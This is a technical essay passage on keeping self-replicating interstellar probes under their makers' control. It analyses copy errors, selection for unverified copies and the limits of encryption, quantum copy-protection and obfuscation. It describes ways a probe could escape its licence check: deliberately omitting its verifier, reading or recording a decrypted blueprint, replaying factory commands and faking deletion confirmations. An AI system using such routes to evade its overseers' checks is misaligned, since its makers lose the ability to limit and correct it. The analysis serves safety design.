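A copy could come to lack the check in four ways. A probe could make an error while copying its blueprint or building its child. Small inherited weaknesses in the check could spread because probes that have them multiply faster. A probe could redesign itself without the check, or someone could capture a probe and alter it. Most of the published debate is about errors, which are the easiest of these dangers to control.

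### Mutant probes

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes because doing so would be suicidal, as Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* recounts. Keith Wiley gives their reason in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. A mutation might lead the probes to destroy their makers' home world, or to multiply without limit until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into probes. Ellery cites the pair for a figure of about 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations. That cannot be right for machines of any substantial size, since the galaxy has only about 10⁴¹ kilograms of ordinary matter, or a milligram per probe. The worry largely remains, though, because craft of ten million tonnes, like the one Freitas designed, would use up the same matter after about 103 doublings.

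Tipler had conceded the danger in the 1980 paper that Sagan and Newman attacked. Wiley reports his answer that, unlike evolution, engineers can plan ahead, so they could build in restrictions that would make any mutant stillborn.

Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj doubted him. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a page of readers' letters in the March 1982 issue of Physics Today, they imagined a code that stops probes from eating one another for raw materials. They thought it would eventually break down because an infallible code would take infinite energy to maintain. They were right that no machine has an error rate of zero, but the origin doesn't need zero. Ellery and Eiben point out in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that the resources needed for error correction grow only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially, so each tenfold reduction in errors takes about the same amount of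 additional resources.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) answers Sagan and Newman differently, arguing that the danger of runaway copying is a reason to limit copying rather than give it up. This is sensible, but it assumes that the copies will stay within the limit.

### The checksum and the human body

Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to make mutants stillborn. Against accidents, a checksum works like the fingerprint in P's licence. The parent computes it from the child's blueprint, compares it with the correct value, and scraps the child if the two differ. If an accident has scrambled the blueprint at random, a checksum of b bits will match with probability 2⁻ᵇ, which is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for 64 bits. Even if all of the galaxy's 100 billion copies began with a damaged blueprint, the chance that any of them passed the check would be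 about five in a billion.

A checksum protects only the file, so inaccurate tools can still produce a defective copy. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Axel Kowald describes how such tools could build slightly worse tools in each generation. In his illustrative model, each generation loses 5% of its function, and copying stops after 45 generations, when function has fallen to 10%. A verifier could fail through this kind of decay. Many of the resulting lines would die out because the rest of the probe would be decaying too, but a verifier might well fail long before the engines did.

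Wiley also argues from biology that, even without any engineering, the galaxy's risk of a cancerous probe should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. A human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of copies needed to explore the galaxy, and many people never have a malignant tumour. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, attributes around 30% of deaths in developed countries to cancer. On Wiley's reasoning, that would put the risk for the whole galaxy at about three in a million.

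The comparison treats building a spacecraft as no more error-prone than dividing a cell. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, call this incorrect because a probe probably has many cell-like components as well as complex software. They still agree with Wiley that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes. Wiley's margin of 100,000 disappears if building one probe offers as many chances of a dangerous error as 100,000 cell divisions. A factory that turns ore into a ten-million-tonne ship must carry out far more operations than that, although only a few of them affect the verifier. Unlike a cancer, which dies with the patient, a line of unverified probes can also go on to the next star.

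The biological argument therefore settles little. The origin still has to meet the target of less than one failure in ten trillion copies to keep the galaxy's risk below 1%.

### Error-correcting codes

Ellery and Eiben want to stop self-replicating machines from evolving at all. They propose storing perhaps five copies of the blueprint, following the example of the Space Shuttle's five computers, and protecting it with several layers of error-correcting code.

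Storing five copies works by majority vote. Suppose each stored bit is wrong with probability 10⁻⁶, which Ellery and Eiben give as a typical error rate for spacecraft. The vote on a bit goes wrong only if at least three of the five copies are wrong. There are ten ways to choose three copies from five, so the probability is about

10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷

A code can achieve something similar with less memory. The Hamming (7,4) code adds three check bits to every four bits of data, so any two valid seven-bit words differ in at least three places. If one bit flips, the damaged word is still closer to the original than to any other valid word, so the decoder can restore it. In general, if any two valid words differ in at least d places, the decoder can correct e errors as long as 2e + 1 ≤ d. Spacecraft already use one such code inside another, and designers can add more layers if they have enough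 memory.

The chance of producing an unverified copy depends on the error rate per bit, the number of bits that matter, and the number of copies. Suppose the blueprint has 1,000 bits that would each disable the verifier if flipped. Across 10¹¹ copies, that makes 10¹⁴ chances for a disabling error. At 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, the rate that Ellery and Eiben consider desirable, the chance of at least one unverified copy is about 10%. At 10⁻¹⁷ it is 0.1%, well below the target. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that copying errors will still eventually appear if the population grows without limit, so their codes slow evolution but do not halt it. But an origin that wants only one probe per star can make this kind of error negligible, provided that the five copies of the blueprint do not all fail together.

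### When checks fail together

The same condition applies to verifiers. Suppose a probe has k checks, each of which fails independently with probability f, and a single event disables them all with probability g. The chance of losing every check is roughly

p ≈ fᵏ + g

Adding checks cannot bring p below g. The table gives the expected number of failures in 10¹¹ copies if each check fails once in 100,000 copies. The last column also includes an event that disables every check once in a billion copies.

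| Checks | All independent | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| 2 | 10 | 110 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.000000001 | 100 |

With a common cause, the galaxy can expect about a hundred unverified copies even if each probe has many more than three checks.

One candidate for a common cause is the device that counts the votes. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) describes how von Neumann dealt with this in a lecture published in 1956. He made the voters redundant as well, and then the voters that check those voters. If a part fails with probability ε, and each level of voting reduces this to aε² for some constant a, then after k levels the probability is

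εₖ = (1/a)(aε)^(2ᵏ)

With a = 3 and ε = 0.001, three levels bring it down to about 2 × 10⁻²¹. The method works only if aε is less than one, and it again assumes independent failures, which real hardware can violate. According to the same article, Sterpone and Violante found in 2005 that up to 13% of radiation upsets could get past triple redundancy in one type of reprogrammable chip. The chip keeps its circuit layout in memory, where radiation could corrupt it.

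The dependence between safeguards is subtler in cancer, where losing one can make the others more likely to fail. A cell that loses one of its genes for repairing mismatched DNA can mutate a hundred to a thousand times faster, as Ellery notes. If one fault in a probe raised the failure rate of each of three verifiers from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², the chance of losing all three would rise from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶.

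Designers can reduce common causes by varying the checks. The Shuttle's fifth computer ran software written by a separate team, in case the other four shared a bug. An origin could have several teams design verifiers that use different circuits and materials. Every probe would still build all its verifiers with the same constructor, but there is no obvious reason careful engineers could not push g below 10⁻¹³ as well.

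### A counter that runs down

Ellery's proposed limit on replication cycles needs no messages from home. He modelled it on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time most human cells divide. These cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions, a point known as the Hayflick limit.

In Ellery's machine, the blueprint sits in magnetic core memory, an old and radiation-resistant technology that stores each bit in a small magnetic ring. Attached to it is a tail of blank memory cells, one for each round of replication the designers allow. A round goes like this:

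1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter keeps track of how many children the parent builds in this round, normally two.
3. The parent builds blank memory for the child, with a tail of the new, shorter length.
4. The parent copies the blueprint into the child's memory.

Parent and children therefore always have tails of the same length, and when the tails run out the whole population stops. If every machine has r children per round and itself survives, the population after i rounds is

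P = (1 + r)ⁱ

With two children per round, 13 rounds produce 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, machines. With one child, a similar population takes 20 or 21 rounds. For the whole galaxy, Ellery reports 424 billion machines after 24 rounds, but his formula gives 3²⁴, or about 282 billion. The larger figure is the sum 3 + 3² + … + 3²⁴, which matches a formula in his earlier paper with Eiben. Since (1 + r)ⁱ already includes the surviving parents, that sum counts the same machines again in every later round.

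Ellery himself points out that if the second counter sticks, the parent can go on building children without shortening its tail. The machine needs this counter only because it builds two children with equal tails in each round. He compares the failure to cancer. Between 85 and 90% of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres again, and most of the others lengthen them by copying from one telomere to another. As a last safeguard, Ellery would store a computer virus that disables the machine's neural networks if the machine starts on a third child in the same round. But the virus relies on a correct count, so a counter stuck at one might never trigger it. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) makes a similar point about living cells, whose self-destruction sometimes fails and can then leave a cancer.

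Ellery proposes several layers of protection, which is reasonable against accidents. But the constructor builds the tail like any other component, so if it can build a tail of 23 cells, it can also build one of 24,000.

### Copies that do not wait

A copy without the verifier has an advantage over its relatives. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that inherited changes in a machine's extra equipment, such as the verifier, let Darwinian evolution begin.

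Take a region a thousand light years from the origin, with 100 probes that ask for a licence before every copy and one that does not. Using Kowald's figures, suppose a probe needs 500 years to reach the next star and 500 years to build a child, after which parent and child both move on. The line that never waits doubles every 1,000 years. The others have to wait another 2,000 years for an answer, so they double every 3,000. After t years the two populations are

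unverified: 2^(t/1000)

licensed: 100 × 2^(t/3000)

After 9,000 years there are 512 unverified probes and 800 licensed ones. After 12,000 years there are 4,096 and 1,600.

Growth cannot stay exponential for long, because nearby stars run out and the probes have to travel farther outwards. The unverified line still spreads faster. If the stars on its route are five light years apart, it covers 10,000 light years in two million years. A line that starts at the origin and has to get a licence from there at every stop needs about 22 million years, because the exchange takes longer as the distance grows.

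The origin could avoid the delay by sending licences ahead of time. The licensed probes would then multiply as fast as the unverified ones until the licences ran out, while the unverified ones would keep multiplying. An origin might well be tempted to send many licences. Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of his 1980 paper, expected probes to reproduce as fast as possible in the early stages of colonisation, at the expense of everything else.

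In living things, selection usually helps to preserve error correction, because organisms with poor DNA repair tend to die out. With a verifier it works the other way. The biophysicist Manfred Eigen derived a limit on the error rate at which selection can preserve a piece of inherited information, which *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* gives as

μ_max = ln s / ν

Here ν is the length of the information and s is the advantage of the working version over the broken one. If probes with a working verifier multiply more slowly than those with a broken one, s is less than one and its logarithm is negative. No error rate is then low enough for selection alone to preserve the verifier, so the codes and fingerprints must preserve it.

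As long as probes check their children's blueprints, selection has little to act on, because a parent scraps any child whose blueprint has changed. A possible exception is a trait that passes from parent to child outside the blueprint, such as a badly calibrated gauge that a probe uses to make the next gauge. If the error made inspections more lenient and therefore building faster, probes with that gauge would gradually outnumber the rest. This is conceivable, since Kowald notes that quality checks require time and hardware. For the most part, though, selection multiplies unverified copies that already exist rather than producing the first one.

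### Redesign and capture

A probe that redesigns itself could omit the check deliberately rather than through an error. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI programs that design their successors, but in that model humans decide how far each program multiplies because they allocate the computing power. An origin would have no such control over a distant probe that had sole use of an asteroid's resources.

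A probe's ability to design new machines depends on what the origin builds. Tipler assumed a machine of roughly human intelligence, and suggested that the origin could save money by having it develop faster spacecraft after it arrived. A machine that can design a new engine can presumably design a probe with no verifier. Ellery and Eiben would rather keep the connections in their machines' neural networks fixed, so that the machines cannot learn. They concede that this is awkward, because hardware varies between machines and each network may need some adjustment to suit its own.

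Error correction doesn't stop a probe from redesigning its blueprint. A decoder restores a damaged blueprint to the nearest valid one, but a probe that rewrites its blueprint can encode the new version as carefully as the old one and give it a new checksum. To get past the signed fingerprint, the probe would still have to start its constructor without the verifier's signal, which it could try to do with the tools in its factory.

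Wiley thinks intelligence makes probes safer, since a highly intelligent machine would notice if one of its offspring were dangerously abnormal. He argues that if we cannot imagine a cancerous runaway among wise humans exploring the galaxy, we should not expect one among probes. That is a fair reply to fears about accidents, but wise humans sometimes drop a rule they think pointless, particularly when the people who made it are far away. Whether a probe would do so depends on its goals. The formula for n independent copies does not apply, because probes built from one blueprint may well reason alike. If one found a good reason to remove its verifier, every other probe in the same position might find it too.

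Capture has had less attention. Wiley sets aside the deliberate release of a malignant probe because neither side of the debate with Sagan and Newman had it in mind. An origin that signs its licences has to consider it, because signatures are meant to defeat people who want to cheat. A captor could study a probe for centuries, work out which connections carry the verifier's signal, and try again after every failure. An accident that cuts three particular wires at once may happen only once in 10¹⁵ copies, but someone who knows which wires they are can cut them in a minute. The chance of such sabotage depends on who lives near the stars the probes visit, and the origin cannot lower it by adding check bits.

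## Encrypting the blueprint so that the origin's key is needed

When P's verifier approves a licence, it sends the controller a go-ahead signal, but a fault or a saboteur could send the same signal. An origin could make the licence harder to bypass by including something in it that the constructor needs. P would carry its blueprint only in encrypted form, and the licence would supply the blueprint key. Without a licence, P would have nothing to build from, even if its verifier had failed.

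This is the strongest reply that cryptography offers. It denies premise 3, that the probe can obtain a description of a probe without a verifier, because P cannot delete the verifier from a text it cannot read. Write Enc(k, I(X)) for the instructions for X, encrypted under the key k. The constructor A can do nothing with the encrypted text alone:

A + Enc(k, I(X)) → A + Enc(k, I(X))

With the key, it can build X:

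A + Enc(k, I(X)) + k → A + Enc(k, I(X)) + k + X

A stuck switch can imitate a go-ahead signal, but random noise has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance, or about one in 10⁷⁷, of matching a 256-bit key. However, the key k also appears on the right of the arrow, so P still has it after building X.

### The Foresight Guidelines

Nanotechnologists were recommending encryption for self-replicating machines by 2000. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had co-sponsored a workshop on safety in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Eric Drexler took part, as did Ralph Merkle, who had helped to invent public-key cryptography in the 1970s. Version 3.7 of the resulting guidelines has two clauses on encryption:

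- A self-replicating device that carries a full description of its own manufacture should encrypt it in such a way that any copying error randomises the blueprint.
- Designers should use encrypted instruction sets to discourage "irresponsible proliferation and piracy".

The first clause deals with accidents and the second with people, so they need different key arrangements. Encryption can ensure that any error ruins the blueprint even if the machine holds its own key. To prevent proliferation, someone else has to hold the key, and the guidelines do not specify who. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a feature closer to the origin's scheme, called "replicator information lockout". The instructions inside the machine stay encrypted until an outside signal unlocks them, all at once or block by block, and a further signal can lock them again.

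*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the physicist Freeman Dyson thought the most interesting idea in the guidelines was encryption as a defence against hijacking. Viruses hijack a cell by getting its machinery to follow their genes. Dyson wondered whether cells had evolved a way to encrypt vital genes against this, and whether it might explain why genes contain introns, stretches that the cell cuts out before using the rest. Introns would give poor protection, since adenoviruses have them too and the cell also cuts those out. The comparison suggests another use for encryption in a probe. If the constructor decrypts everything it receives before following it, an unencrypted foreign blueprint will turn into noise. This works only if nobody can give the constructor instructions that bypass decryption.

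The Foresight Institute kept both clauses in its 2004 version, though by then it advised against using self-replicating machines at all. In a draft of the sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included encryption in a proposed study of safe nanotechnology, but the final law provided only for a study of molecular self-assembly.

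Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that machines with such blueprints would hardly evolve, because natural selection needs inherited differences that affect reproduction, and a machine with a scrambled blueprint has no offspring. A reader objected that some dangerous changes take only one mutation, such as one that disables the circuit that stops a nanobot from replicating. P's verifier is a circuit of this kind, but scrambling stops single mutations too, provided that they are in the blueprint. It does not stop faults that probes pass on outside the blueprint, such as a badly calibrated gauge.

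### What one flipped bit does

Many ordinary ciphers do not scramble a damaged blueprint. A stream cipher uses the key to generate a long string of random-looking bits, called the keystream, and combines it with the text one bit at a time. The operation is exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If B is the blueprint, S the keystream and C the encrypted text, then

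C = B ⊕ S and B = C ⊕ S

Encrypting four bits of blueprint, 1011, with four bits of keystream, 0110, gives 1101. If radiation flips the third bit of the encrypted text, it becomes 1111, which decrypts to 1001. Only the third bit of the decrypted blueprint is wrong.

A stream cipher also lets people edit the blueprint without the key. Suppose a saboteur knows what some passage B says and wants it to say B′ instead. Replacing C with

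C′ = C ⊕ B ⊕ B′

is enough, because C′ ⊕ S = B′. A saboteur who knew how the blueprint described the verifier, and where, could put in a description of a plain wire, padded to the same length. The next genuine licence would then open a blueprint for an unverified copy.

Mouha and Dworkin (2023), in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a review for the US standards agency NIST, describe this weakness in two standard encryption methods, CTR and OFB. They also mention that people in online forums often wrongly assume that damaged encrypted text is unrecoverable. Other methods spread the damage a little further. AES, the usual standard, encrypts blocks of 128 bits, and if it handles each block separately, one flipped bit randomises one block on decryption. In CBC, which links each block to the one before, a flipped bit damages one block plus one bit, as Mouha (2023) showed in a comparison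 of the methods. A blueprint of ten billion bits, roughly the information in a set of human chromosomes, has 78 million such blocks. If the ruined block was in the verifier's description, the rest of the probe might work perfectly.

To get the effect the guidelines ask for, every part of the decrypted blueprint has to depend on every part of the encrypted one. Rivest, in *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform*, achieved this with an extra stage before ordinary encryption. It works like this:

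1. Pick a random key and use it to disguise every block of the message.
2. Compute a short digest of each disguised block, combine all the digests with the random key, and add the result as a final block.
3. Encrypt the whole package under the real key.

The recipient needs an exact copy of every block to recover the random key. If one block is damaged, the recovered key is wrong and the whole message turns into noise. The third stage is essential because anyone who has all the blocks can extract the random key, as stated in the documentation for a Python version, *Module AllOrNothing*. Rivest's method also slows down anyone trying to guess the real key, because they have to decrypt the entire message to test each guess. With 78 million blocks, this slows the search as much as making the key 26 bits longer.

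A wide-block cipher encrypts a whole message as one block. *Requirements for Cryptographic Accordions* (Chen, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) sets out what NIST wants from such a cipher. One requirement is that changing any bit of the input should randomise every bit of the output, in both encryption and decryption. Even the smaller versions would have to accept messages of 2⁴⁸ bits, or about 35 terabytes, so a long blueprint could be encrypted as a single message. NIST (2025) has proposed three of these ciphers, all based on an existing design, HCTR2.

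Scrambling the blueprint means that any uncorrected error makes a probe sterile. At the typical spacecraft error rate of one bit in a million, a blueprint of ten billion bits would contain about 10,000 errors. Designers would therefore have to encrypt the blueprint first and add the error-correcting code afterwards, so that a probe could repair the encrypted text without being able to read it. If the code reduced the error rate to 10⁻¹⁷ per bit, a probe would lose its blueprint about once in ten million copies.

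Authenticated encryption rejects altered text instead of scrambling it. In one method that Chen and colleagues describe, the sender adds τ zeros to the message before encrypting it with a wide-block cipher, and the recipient checks for the zeros after decrypting. Altered text passes with a probability of at most 2⁻τ, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for 128 zeros. GCM, a widely used alternative, encrypts with CTR and adds a separate tag that the recipient checks.

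Under GCM, safety depends on that check. If a probe skipped it, changing bits in the encrypted blueprint would change only the same bits in the decrypted one, so a saboteur could disable the check and edit the blueprint as before. With a wide-block cipher, an altered blueprint decrypts to noise whether or not the probe checks for the zeros. The check then only keeps the factory from wasting material on meaningless instructions.

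### Turning a signature into a key

The origin's signing key does not decrypt anything. Checking a signature shows only whether it is valid, so the check can't supply a key to the blueprint. The origin could put a separate blueprint key in each licence, but it would then have to keep a second set of secrets and send each one with the right signature.

Identity-based encryption combines the two. Adi Shamir proposed it for email in 1984, and Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published a practical version in 2001. A sender encrypts a message using only the recipient's address and a central authority's public key, and the recipient asks the authority for the matching key. Moni Naor noticed that this key also serves as the authority's signature on the address. The origin can act as the authority and use a licence in place of an address. If P is probe 17, the origin's signature on "probe 17, child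 2" is the key that opens the blueprint for P2.

Boneh and Franklin's method uses points on an elliptic curve, which one can add together to get further points. Let G be a fixed public point and x the origin's signing key. The public key is xG, meaning G added to itself x times, and nobody can feasibly work out x from it. A public function h turns any message m into a point h(m). The signature on m is

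s = x·h(m)

The method also needs a pairing, a function e that takes two points and returns a number, such that for any points G and H and whole numbers a and b,

e(aG, bH) = e(G, H)^(ab)

To lock a blueprint so that only the signature on m will open it, the origin picks a random number r, computes

k = e(xG, h(m))^r

and encrypts the blueprint under a key derived from k. It stores the point rG beside the encrypted blueprint and destroys r and k. When the licence arrives, the probe computes

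e(rG, s) = e(rG, x·h(m)) = e(G, h(m))^(rx) = k

Encrypting the blueprint requires only the public key, so the origin can do it long before it decides whether to issue the licence. Decrypting it requires s, which only the holder of x can make. The security rests on the assumption that nobody can feasibly compute k from the public values. A large quantum computer could compute it, but cryptographers have other versions of the scheme that they expect to resist quantum attacks.

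A false licence now fails without any help from the verifier. It gives the wrong k, and the blueprint decrypts to noise.

### Who encrypts the grandchildren's blueprints?

Suppose P builds two children, P1 and P2, and each of them builds two of its own. P1's children are P11 and P12, and P2's are P21 and P22. That makes seven probes, counting P, and six licences. L1 opens the blueprint from which P builds P1. But somebody has to encrypt the blueprints for P11 and P12 that P1 must carry when it leaves.

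P could do the encryption itself. Once L1 has opened the blueprint, P encrypts it again under the origin's public key, once for the message "P1, child 1" and once for "P1, child 2", and installs both versions in P1. The origin then has to supply only signatures, and P1 can read neither version until its own licences arrive. But P has held the plain text, and P2 is the same machine as P1 apart from its serial number, so P no longer needs L2 to build it. The origin could program P to erase the plain text after building P1, but that adds another step that a fault or a saboteur could prevent.

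P could also pass the encrypted blueprint on without reading it, since von Neumann's copier can duplicate encrypted instructions as easily as readable ones. All seven probes would then have the same encrypted text, and the same key would decrypt it. When the origin releases that key for P1, P can use it again for P2. P can also install the key in P1, which can then build P11 and P12 without contacting the origin. P can even send the key by radio to any other probe with the same text. Identity-based encryption does not help, because even if the origin encrypted the shared key separately for each child, each child's licence would unlock the same key.

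The remaining possibility is that the origin encrypts a separate blueprint for every descendant, each under its own key. L1 then opens P1's blueprint and no other. If the origin does this before launch, P has to carry all six encrypted blueprints, use two itself, and give two to each child. For n generations of descendants and a blueprint of b bits, the first probe carries

2b + 4b + … + 2ⁿb = (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2)b

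Reaching 100 billion stars takes 36 generations. At ten billion bits per blueprint, the total is about 1.4 × 10²¹ bits, or 170 million terabytes. A civilisation that builds starships might manage that, but von Neumann's design needs only one blueprint for all generations. Here, P's blueprint would in effect contain the blueprints of all its descendants, and the series would go on for ever unless it had a fixed last generation.

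The origin could instead transmit each encrypted blueprint along with its licence. At a thousand bits per second, sending ten billion bits would take about four months, which is short compared with the 500 years P needs to build a probe. But the origin would still have to prepare and send a blueprint for every probe in the galaxy.

Encrypting a separate blueprint for each child does not make the second licence necessary. The encrypted blueprints look unrelated, but they describe nearly identical machines, so P can use L1 to decrypt one and build both P1 and P2 from it. Giving the two children different designs would not help, because P could build two copies of P1.

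### Before the first licence

Encryption is most useful before P has built anything. Suppose someone captures P at Barnard's Star while it is waiting for L1. The captor can remove the verifier and wire the controller to start at once, but the constructor will have only ciphertext to work from. The captor also cannot cut the verifier out of the stored blueprint, as long as the origin used a wide-block cipher or Rivest's transform. An accidental failure of the gate is just as harmless at this stage. A verifier alone offers none of this protection, because if it failed, a working constructor would have a blueprint it could read.

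How much the captor learns depends on what the origin leaves unencrypted. P grows its factory without a licence, so it must be able to read the factory's instructions, and the factory includes the tools that make every part of a probe. The origin could still hide, for example, the engine designs and the order of final assembly. It could hide more by requiring a licence for the factory too, but P would then have to wait for a key before it could start mining. The captor could also learn by taking P apart.

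If nobody captures P, this protection lasts until L1 arrives and P has to read the blueprint in order to build from it.

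## Why decrypting a blueprint once gives it away

When L1 arrives, P uses it to decrypt the blueprint, because the constructor can follow only plain instructions. P then has the plain text as well as the encrypted version and the key:

Enc(k, I(X)) + k → Enc(k, I(X)) + k + I(X)

The plain text I(X) remains after the constructor has built X, so P can find the passage that describes the verifier and delete it. A careful designer would give the plain text only to the constructor and have the copier duplicate only the encrypted version. But the copier would duplicate the plain text just as well if a fault or a saboteur supplied it.

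Film and music companies have the same problem. A studio can encrypt a film all the way to the television, but the screen has to show a visible picture, which a camera can record. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, Aaronson (2011) attributes the trouble software and music CD makers have had with copying to classical physics, which lets anyone who can read information copy it without limit. Filming a screen loses some quality, but a constructor needs exact instructions, so a probe that records them has a perfect copy.

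### Quantum copy-protection

Quantum physics might offer a way to prevent copying, because no machine can copy an unknown quantum state in general. In work he first presented in 2009, Aaronson asked whether a vendor could turn a program into a quantum state that customers could run but not duplicate. A good candidate for this protection is a password checker, which answers "yes" to one secret string and "no" to everything else, so a customer can run it a billion times without finding the password. Aaronson proposed two schemes for such programs, and Coladangelo, Majenz and Poremba, in *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model*, later proved some security for a wider class of programs.

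Aaronson also proved that copy-protection is impossible for any function that a user can learn from its inputs and outputs. A pirate can run the protected program, work out what it does, and write any number of ordinary programs for the same function. A scheme has security s if, when a pirate turns k protected programs into k + r programs, on average at most k + (1 − s)r of them answer a test question correctly. If a learner can produce a program that answers correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, then no scheme for that function can have security δ + 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the input length in bits.

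A fixed blueprint is the easiest case for a pirate. Aaronson's paper does not discuss probes, but his theorem applies to them as follows:

1. Take a blueprint of ten billion bits and let f(i) be its i-th bit. Each input i is then 34 bits long.
2. Any quantum state from which P can build a probe must let P compute f(i) for every i, because the constructor needs every instruction.
3. Each f(i) has one right answer, so reading it hardly disturbs the state. By a lemma of Aaronson's, if a measurement gives some result with probability 1 − ε, one can afterwards restore the state to within a distance of √ε.
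4. P can therefore go on to the next bit, and after the last one it has the whole blueprint as ordinary text.

P makes no errors in learning f, so δ is 0 and no scheme can have a security of even 2⁻³⁴, or about one in 17 billion. A pirate has to do extra work to learn the function of most programs, but here the constructor already reads every bit while building P1.

Later research has not removed this limit. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (Aaronson, Liu and colleagues) showed how to protect any program that nobody can learn from its behaviour, if users can run certain helper programs without seeing inside them. *More is Less* (2026), which protects programs even from pirates who hold several copies, still treats unlearnability as a key requirement.

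A quantum blueprint would also suit a self-replicating machine poorly, because von Neumann's copier could not duplicate it. P could pass the blueprint on to P1 or P2, but not both. To give it to both, P would first have to turn it into ordinary text.

### Hiding how a program works

An origin might instead hide the blueprint inside a program that P runs. The program would check the licence and then direct the factory, but nobody could tell from its code how it worked. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) defined it precisely. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original, and anything someone can efficiently work out from its code, they must also be able to work out just by running it.

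Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. They constructed a family of programs whose source code anyone can recover from any working version, although someone who can only run them learns practically nothing about it. The examples are contrived, and the proof leaves open some weaker definitions of obfuscation. The most important of these, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026) notes that cryptographers have constructed it from well-founded assumptions. But a quantum computer would break one of those assumptions, and nobody has found an equally well-founded replacement. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, conceded in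 June 2026 that a secure and usable version was still out of reach, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*.

Commercial obfuscators offer no such guarantees. In an essay on the impossibility result, Barak describes a cycle in which an industry adopts an obfuscator, someone breaks it, and the industry builds another. An origin could hardly keep replacing broken obfuscators on a probe six light years away.

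Even a perfect obfuscator would not let the origin hide a blueprint from someone with a licence. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014), such a tool would protect everything except the legitimate inputs and outputs, and for a licence holder the blueprint is the output. The obfuscator could hide the blueprint from someone without a licence, but encryption already does that. Aaronson observes that learnable functions are easy to obfuscate, for the disappointing reason that their code reveals nothing a user could not learn by running them.

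A cleverer program would send the factory's tools one command at a time, never outputting the blueprint as text, and choose each command based on sensor readings of the ore, temperature and tool wear. There might be so many possible readings that nobody could learn how the program would respond to all of them. Aaronson's theorem would then not apply, and obfuscation might hide how the program chooses its commands.

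But P does not need to know how the program chooses its commands. To build P2, it only has to repeat the commands that built P1. Those commands must reach the motors, so P can record them on the way and replay them later without running the program or presenting a licence. The recording might fail if the ore had changed or a tool had worn down, but P would be using the same factory and could refine its materials to the same standard. It could also compare the recording with P1 to find out which commands made which parts, then leave out the ones that made the verifier. Obfuscation protects a company whose customers need to run the program again for each new calculation, but P can reuse the commands from a single build.

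### Decrypting one step at a time

P could also avoid having the whole blueprint in plain text at once. Suppose the origin divides the blueprint into 1,000 equal passages, each with its own key. P decrypts one passage, follows its instructions, and erases it before decrypting the next. At most a thousandth of the blueprint is then readable at any moment.

This is a good precaution against some accidents. If P fails to erase one passage, it keeps only that passage, which is useless without the rest. P would have to miss every erasure to end up with the full text by accident. That would be extremely unlikely if the failures were independent, but one faulty circuit could disable the eraser for all 1,000 passages.

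The method does not restrain a probe that has the goal of keeping the text, or one that a captor has altered. Such a probe can store each passage before erasing it, and will have all of them by the time P1 is finished. The origin could withhold each key until P confirmed that it had erased the previous passage. At Barnard's Star, each exchange would take twelve years, so 1,000 passages would take 12,000 years, compared with 500 to build a probe. The confirmation would also prove nothing, because P could send the same one whether or not it had kept a copy. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* that nobody can prove the deletion of classical data, because its holder may have made any number of copies. The origin could therefore save time, without losing any security, by sending the keys on a fixed timetable, one every six months for 500 years.

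### Programs that run once

A one-time program lets its user choose one input, returns its output, and then stops working. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed the idea in 2008. Ordinary software cannot work this way, because a user can copy the program before running it. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original design therefore relied on a special device that holds two strings, s₀ and s₁. The user enters 0 or 1, and the device outputs the chosen string and destroys itself. The design is secure only if nobody can get inside the device.

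Several researchers hoped that quantum measurement could do the same job, since it often destroys what it measures. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila showed in 2013 that it cannot if the program is deterministic, meaning that each input has only one possible output. The user can run such a program again like this:

1. Run it on an input x, and measure the output f(x). The output was certain, so the measurement leaves the state unchanged.
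2. Run the whole computation backwards, which restores the program to its original state.
3. Start again with a different input.

A program that outputs a fixed blueprint is deterministic. In *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirm that even the best achievable security for deterministic programs cannot limit them to a single use. They also prove that, if certain problems are hard for quantum computers, no general method can make all other programs leak as little as possible.

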